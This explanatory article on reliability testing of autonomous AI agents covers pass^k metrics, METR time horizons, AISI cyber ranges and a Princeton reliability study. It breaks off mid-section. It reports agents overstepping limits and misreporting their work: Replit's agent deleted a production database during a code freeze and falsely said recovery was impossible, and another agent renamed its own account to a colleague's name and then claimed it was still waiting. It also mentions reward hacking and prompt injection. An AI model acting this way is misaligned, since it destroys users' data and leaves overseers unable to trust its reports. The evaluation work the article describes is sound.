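# Testing autonomous AI agents for reliability when the stakes are high

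## What does it mean for an autonomous agent to be reliable?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. It sometimes works for hours without anyone reviewing the individual steps. Before anyone gives an agent important work, reliability testing tries to establish how often it will fail at that work, under which conditions, and how much damage the failures will do. The field is young. In *New Paper* (2026), a post introducing their study of the subject, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the AI industry had no good tools for measuring reliability and no good definition of it.

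A failure in July 2025 shows what a definition of reliability has to cover. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a platform that turns plain-language requests into working software. After nine days, the agent deleted the live production database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without permission, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. By SaaStr's own account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway and it worked, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

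Nearly all of this comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. The reason for the deletion is less certain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced a message about panicking at empty query results, but this is weak evidence because a model can generate a plausible story whether or not it matches what went on inside the model. It is clearer how commands issued during development could reach real records. The development and live versions of the application shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised.

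Difficulty had little to do with the problem, since the agent could plainly do the work. Earlier that month Lemkin had built a prototype in a few hours, and the day before his mood turned he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

### Agent, harness and run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks. The two work in a loop. The harness assembles a text containing the instructions, the history so far and a description of the available tools. The model continues that text, often with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends the updated text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness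 reaches a limit.

A test score therefore applies to the model and its harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes the same point. Anyone who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another has tested a different agent from the one they deploy. In the Replit case, Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, all of which change what surrounds the model. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so the same bad command would not delete anything.

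A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Runs of the same task differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, from its outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

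### High stakes and adversaries

A setting is high-stakes when an agent can do things that nobody can reverse, and those things take effect before a person checks them. Lemkin was lucky to get the data back, because the agent had advised against trying. Other actions cannot be reversed at all. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not undo its effects on outside services, and that a restored agent may send the same payment twice.

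How reliable an agent must be depends partly on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews what a tool suggests, from automation, where the output takes effect directly. A coding assistant that proposes a bad variable name is a nuisance, but equally erratic output from an unattended agent running an industrial plant would be intolerable. The reliability required also depends on scale. Fortune (2026) contrasts small teams, which can absorb a mistake in AI-written code, with Amazon, where one bad deployment can reach millions of customers.

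A setting is adversarial when someone is trying to make the agent fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, calls such people "intruders" and describes them as trying to exceed whatever authority they have. An intruder may not need access to the system to attack an agent, because hostile instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads can be enough. This is called prompt injection. The Replit agent deleted a database without being attacked. If someone had wanted to attack it, the rate of accidental deletions would no longer have been the relevant measure, because an attacker looks for one input that works and then uses it again.

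### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether the agent can do the task. Evaluators usually measure it by the average success rate over a set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says this average is useful for learning what agents can do but may hide important nuances.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control use the word "reliability". They found four recurring concerns, which they turned into twelve metrics. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result each time under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change, such as when a tool times out or a customer words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a guide to whether it is right. Safety,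 which they deliberately define narrowly, is whether the harm stays limited when the agent fails. The Replit agent did badly on at least predictability and safety, because it made a confident false claim about recovery and its failure was severe. If SaaStr is right that empty query results set off the deletion, the agent was not robust either. A single incident is not enough to judge its consistency.

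Rabanser and colleagues treat all four properties as independent of capability. It is easy to accept that an agent can be reliable without being capable, since a script that only resets passwords may do so perfectly for years. It is less clear that a highly capable agent can be unreliable, because an agent that succeeded at everything would have no failures to be unpredictable or severe. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that, for unattended high-stakes work, the other properties would stop mattering only somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% success. They doubt that current kinds of agents are on course to reach that level. Even at 99.999%, ten in a million transactions would fail, and it matters whether those failures misspell ten names or empty ten accounts.

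Engineers outside AI define reliability more strictly. The US standards agency NIST, quoting an international standard, defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Avižienis and colleagues define it as "continuity of correct service". They treat safety as a separate attribute and use dependability as the umbrella term for both, meaning the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Wang and colleagues suggest reading "reliability" in most papers on agents as dependability, which is sensible, although the looser usage has stuck. The phrase "under given conditions" in the strict definition is worth keeping, because nobody can call an agent reliable without naming its operating conditions, meaning the tasks, tools, permissions, users and environment for which someone has approved it.

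### Fault, error and failure

The same engineering tradition distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, whether it is hidden inside the system or visible to users. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before causing one.

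In the Replit case, the shared database was a dormant fault for days. A destructive command activated it, the emptied tables were the error, and the failure came when the application could no longer show its records. The definition includes the words "judged or supposed" because an investigator could equally well name the model's choice of command as the fault. The cause an investigator picks tends to determine what gets repaired.

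Wang and colleagues give an example with a longer gap between cause and symptom. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up in the directory, the agent used its administrator rights to rename its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The fault was the decision to rename the account. The errors were the renamed account and the agent's record that it had asked Alex, and the failure was the unfinished task. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have left the account renamed.

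The distinction between errors and failures determines what a tester needs to check. An agent that makes a malformed tool call, notices it and corrects it has made an error but has not failed. An agent that discloses a customer's data while reaching a correct answer has failed, and a grader that checks only the answer will miss the failure.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers mostly score repeated runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits work where a successful attempt can be identified. For example, a programmer can have an agent write eight versions of a function, test each one and keep one that passes. The estimator now in use comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and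 colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, for work where every attempt counts. If eight customers bring the same request, each gets one run, so a failed run leaves a customer without a resolution even if the other seven runs succeed.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, and the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds in all of eight runs (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while the chance that it succeeds in at least one (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also has an average success rate of 90%, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes its result.

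| How success is spread over tasks | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds in 90% of runs | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half in 80% of runs | 90% | 58% | almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. With independent runs, an average success rate of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, so the average alone doesn't determine an agent's pass^8. If all the failures come from one task that never succeeds, a company can find that task, exclude it from the operating conditions and use the agent for the rest. It can't do this when failures are spread evenly over all tasks. This is why *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each task twenty times and counts separately the tasks that succeed every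 time and those that never do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a low pass^k combined with a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

Estimating these quantities takes some care. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the formulas in Yao and colleagues are, for each task,

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

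which the tester then averages over tasks. The first is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only nine of them avoid the failed one, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. The shortcut (c/n)^k, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives as the definition, would return 43%. The longer formula is correct on average and the shortcut tends to come out too high, but with so few runs neither is worth much: an agent whose true rate is 90% will succeed ten times out of ten in about a third of such tests, and both formulas then return 100%.

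*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate raised to the power k only if the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Runs may not be independent, because an outage at the model's provider, for instance, can make many fail at once.

Pass^k measures consistency and little else, so *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* goes too far in also calling it the true measure of readiness for unsupervised use. A failure counts the same whether the agent hands the customer to a human or deletes the customer's account.

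### Two families of test

One type of test gives an agent increasingly difficult tasks, from simple to very demanding, and records the hardest ones it can still complete. Anthropic recommends that such tests start with a low pass rate, since testers learn nothing new about an agent's limits from tasks it already handles.

The other family of tests keeps the task ordinary and makes the conditions harder. The examiner has the learner repeat a route they can already drive, every morning for a year, in rain, with a warning light on, and occasionally with another driver trying to force them off the road. For an agent, this means repeating the same refund request many times, making tools return errors on purpose, letting the agent run until something breaks, or hiring people to attack it. Anthropic describes tasks moving from the first family to the second once an agent has mastered them. Testers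 then check whether the agent still does the task reliably, rather than whether it can do it at all.

A test of either family is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. If a test on simulated refunds is valid, for example, an airline can learn something from a high score about how the agent would handle real ones. The related step of validation, in the definition NIST quotes, is confirming by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

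## What do tests with ever harder tasks measure?

The best-known set of tasks ordered by difficulty comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and summarises each agent's performance as a 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. People often misread the number as the length of time an agent can work alone. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes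 sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

### Tasks, timings and runs

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR built its January 2026 version of the ladder. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks have to be self-contained so that a person and an agent start with the same information, which makes the comparison fair but removes much of what real work involves. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

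METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

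METR first tries a model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Programs and human reviewers search the results for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work as intended. The process takes at least a week or two.

### The curve and what it implies at 99%

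The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, METR's curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h the fraction is one half. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with β = 1 each doubling of the task's length halves the odds. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and reading it as the way an agent's risk of failure develops during a single task takes further assumptions.

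Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability q:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose β is 1 and h is 8 hours, so the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a full working day. Its 80% horizon is then 8 × 0.2/0.8, or 2 hours. Its 99% horizon is 8 × 0.01/0.99 hours, so the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than about 5 minutes.

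The 5 minutes is much less secure than the 2 hours, because a small change in the slope moves it a long way:

| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1.25 | 8 hours | 2 hours 38 minutes | 12 minutes |

Between the first row and the last, the 80% horizon nearly doubles, while the 99% horizon grows eightfold. Checking the 99% figure directly would be hard. If a tester ran 20 tasks of five minutes each six times, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about once, and an agent with a rate of 97% about four times. A single task with a broken scoring program would add six failures, which is more than the difference between the two agents.

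The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an agent fails 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, it has no 99% horizon, but the formula will still return one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but a company could not work out the length of the 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

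*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It calls the logistic curve a convenient functional form, not a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down. It also tests a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves rank the models almost identically and give similar horizons, so the choice of curve matters little for comparing models around the middle of the range.

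A 50% horizon also doesn't show which half of the tasks will fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is common across models. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data on 26 models that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and followed the fitted curve. Much of what looks like chance in the curve is therefore a difference between tasks. A company would have to test tasks individually to learn which ones its agent always completes, because it couldn't work this out from their length.

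### Why the top of the ladder has few tasks

A test saturates when the best agents succeed at nearly every task in it, because testers can then no longer tell which of them is stronger. METR's test came close to this early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails, and the test had very few of the second kind left. By May METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

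More long tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the 228-task version, raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. If four people each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 160 hours of skilled work to time one task, and failed attempts produce no timing. A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong forum post about the benchmark, estimates that the still incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years. The comment adds that most tasks longer than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so adding longer tasks may also make the benchmark less valid.

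Cotra, who works at METR, raises the more basic problem that length may stop measuring difficulty once tasks are long enough. Ten people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, but a project that takes one person six months usually splits into smaller pieces. Cotra compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred thirty-second tasks. If long projects are mostly like this, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that splitting projects up will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead.

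### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

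*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks on the new ladder of tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, and the January version of the ladder gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

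Faisal gives no confidence interval, which matters because the uncertainty can be large for horizons this long. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was twelve times the lower one. The work week is therefore best taken as a rough indication of scale. If it is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, and the slope is about 1, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be around 10 hours and its 99% horizon around 24 minutes, though the doubts described above apply to the 99% figure.

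Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. OpenAI described a similar gap in its own data that week, according to Faisal.

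Philosophy grading is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with a company's database. But high-stakes work often includes decisions that no scoring program covers, such as whether a strange query result is a reason to stop and ask someone. The time horizon doesn't measure how agents handle those decisions, because METR's automatically scored tasks leave them out.

### Statistical criticisms

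The time horizon depends on the assumption that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a method used in many standardised exams. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. This let them plot each task's difficulty for AI against the time it took people.

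Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains were tenfold and look equal on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, their model predicted held-out results better than a straight-line model on all twelve of their measures. The correction matters mainly for models from the time of GPT-4, some of whose new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

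Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's chart seems to show ability at software tasks well, though there is some doubt about using human time as the unit on its vertical axis. That doubt could grow as the tests add longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily among tasks that take days or weeks. Human time may not suit other kinds of work at all. Nguyen and Fithian point to earlier studies in which it was a poor guide to AI success on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

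Moss (2026) focuses on the 80% horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, and Zhao reports that when Moss allowed for this, the 80% horizon moved by about a factor of ten. It moved so much because the horizon can be defined in two ways. It can be the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length. GPT-5's results show that typical tasks soon become easy as they get shorter, but the agent keeps failing the unusually hard ones. Those failures lower the average, so the second horizon is much shorter than the first. A company that gives an agent whatever work comes in needs to know the second horizon.

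METR expected smaller corrections. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note from March 2026, it suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. METR had not yet explored statistical models in which a task's difficulty for an AI can differ from what the time humans need would predict, but it thought these fairly unlikely to push estimates outside the existing confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian have since shown that such models can do so for the GPT-4 generation.

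Another weakness is that METR's analysis treats the human task times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that varies with task length could change that rate. For instance, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the chart would understate progress.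 ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

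All these corrections leave intact the ranking of models with very different horizons and the finding that horizons on checkable software work have grown exponentially, doubling every few months in recent years. But the estimated horizon for any one model could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and an 80% horizon by more.

### A ladder of simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents' hacking ability on increasingly difficult cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The agent's task is to take over the network, so the tests measure how much harm it could do as an attacker, not how well it would resist an attack on itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a series of harder ranges.

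AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for the hardest test so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

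| Model | Completed runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range went from unsolved to saturated between one generation of models and the next, so its success rate no longer distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from its successor. The two models still differ in time and cost, as the newer one needed a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money.

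Those figures also suit AISI's question, because someone trying to break into a network can keep trying. At this price, even a model that succeeded in only one run in ten would be dangerous, since each break-in would cost under $2,000 on average. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's threshold for the most serious hacking ability.

The conditions were easier than a real attacker would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which someone using the public versions cannot just do, and a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. The network also had no active defenders. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took, and lock it out. The results show that the models can find a way through a hardened network that nobody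 is watching. A range with people defending it would be a harder test.

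## How steady is an agent when a task is repeated or disturbed?

An agent that can do difficult tasks may still give two customers different answers to the same request. To test how steady an agent is, a tester has to repeat tasks it can already do, then reword them, break its tools or change the format of its data. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this in the study that introduced the four properties of reliability described earlier. They published it in February 2026 and revised it in June for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score between 0 and 1, and score safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide a rare disaster.

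### What the Princeton team did

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. These questions are simple in concept but take several steps, such as searching the web, opening an attached spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second set was 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out another 24 in which other researchers had found errors. A program grades GAIA by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one, and τ-bench by comparing the airline's final database with the state it should be in.

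Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with faults in the tools, and with reformatted data. After each agent had finished, they also asked it how confident it was that it had succeeded.

### Consistency

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeed, p, and measure how far it is from an even split. An agent's outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

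$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

Suppose an agent approves a valid refund in three runs out of five. Its success rate is 0.6, so it scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. With four successes it would score 0.36, and with five it would score 1. It would also score 1 with no successes, because the formula measures whether the runs agree, not whether they are right. On pass^k, an agent that fails every run scores 0.

The February version of the study had a mistake in this formula. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's live results page, any task with mixed results scored zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The scores below use the corrected formula.

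Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different true scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64 if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks and 1 if it always fails the same tenth of them. The score still depends partly on accuracy. An agent with 90% average success can't score below 0.64, while one with 50% can score 0. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

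Scores on the tracker run from 0.55 for the least steady agent to 0.87 for the steadiest. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 14% and 20% of tasks. A score of 0.55 means that it did so for between 47% and 70%. The true share of such tasks is probably higher, because five runs can miss an occasional failure.

These figures come from unusually favourable conditions. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. Runs still differed, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which of two closely matched words the model picks. Companies sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, so the team warns that the study may overestimate how reliable their agents can be.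 Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so their consistency scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

The team also compared the steps that agents took in different runs, measuring both the mix of actions and their order. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in another. The mix of actions is the same, so the runs agree 100% on that measure. They agree only 50% on order, because two of the four steps must be replaced to turn one sequence into the other. All 15 agents scored higher on the mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than on order (0.58 to 0.78).

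Whether an agent needs to do a task the same way every time depends on the work. An auditor who has to approve a procedure will want the agent to follow it in the same order every time. In other work, variation may be harmless or even useful, since an agent that knows several ways to do a task can switch when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the measure of this consistency where flexibility is an advantage.

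Agents also varied in the resources they used when repeating the same task. To measure this, the team divides the standard deviation of each resource, such as money, time or number of calls, by its mean, and averages the results. The tracker's scores for resource consistency correspond to typical variation of about 21% to 39% of the mean. That much variation is tolerable for a monthly budget but awkward for a task with a strict deadline.

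### Robustness

The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right).$$

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when its tools malfunction, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.9. This ratio measures the overall loss of accuracy but doesn't show which tasks the agent newly fails. If an agent fails ten tasks it used to pass and passes ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1.

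The results for the three disturbances, calculated from the tracker's scores for all 15 agents, are as follows:

| Disturbance | Lowest | Average | Highest | Agents that lost more than a tenth of their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Changed data formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 9 |

Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive, since one might expect a broken tool to harm performance more than a casually worded request. The pattern may arise partly because the test of broken tools was mild.

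#### Tool faults

The team used fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose during a run. A program between the agent and its tools triggered a fault in 20% of calls. Most faults were obvious. Timeouts made up 30% of all faults, server errors 25%, refusals because of too many requests 20%, and network failures 15%. The remaining 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

Few of these faults would have reached the agent if the program worked as the published pseudocode describes. In the pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. The agent would therefore have seen a fault in only about 2% of its calls, and about two-thirds of runs with 20 calls would have contained no visible fault.

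The faults that did get through were mostly easy to recognise. After a timeout, the agent can tell that something went wrong and try again. An empty reply is more dangerous because the agent may take it to mean that there are no records. According to SaaStr, empty query results set off the Replit deletion. In the Princeton test, only about one call in 2,400 would have returned an empty reply because of an injected fault. The high scores therefore show that agents cope with occasional, obvious faults, but they are weak evidence about faults that look like valid replies.

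Some of the agents' tolerance for faults may come from the harness, which already retried some failed requests automatically. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and they say that others could produce qualitatively different results. A company that wants to know how its own agent handles faults would have to inject them into its own harness, preferably with a larger share of incomplete and empty replies.

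#### Changed formats

For the second disturbance, the team changed the form of the data without changing its meaning. In the airline tasks, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and an extra layer of labels appeared around each reply. These changes barely affected most agents, though they would break software that expects exact field names.

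Rabanser and colleagues used the middle of three intensities, which left out harsher changes such as abbreviating the field names or adding irrelevant text. They also didn't test a database migration or an update that changes how a tool works. They acknowledge that agents in real use will meet a wider range of changes.

#### Reworded instructions

To test sensitivity to wording, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One formal question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In the airline tasks, the simulated customer could keep up the casual style for the rest of the conversation.

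The formula's maximum of 1 can't explain an average loss as large as 14%. It biases scores downwards, because lucky results can't offset unlucky ones, but it applies equally to the other two disturbances, where the losses were much smaller.

A more serious problem is that the rewritten instructions may not always have meant the same thing as the originals. The team told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, then removed stray formatting and very short outputs, but the paper doesn't describe anyone checking the meaning. One of its example rewrites names Paris, which lets the agent skip a step of the original question. Other rewrites may have made tasks harder, which could explain some of the loss.

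Most of the leading models handled the rewording well in the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, which changes the rest of the run. If this is right, a company whose agent does open-ended work should be more worried about wording than one whose agent follows a fixed procedure.

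The paper also argues that rewording tests could have revealed whether Replit's agent would obey a ban on deleting the database however the user phrased it. That is plausible, but the team didn't test Replit's agent, and their robustness score might not have revealed the problem. If an agent ignored the ban in one task out of a hundred, its accuracy would hardly change. The tester would have to check whether the agent obeyed the ban under each wording.

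### Predictability

An unreliable agent is easier to use if it knows when it has probably failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues showed the agent the history of its run and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the result was correct. They combine these reports in a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

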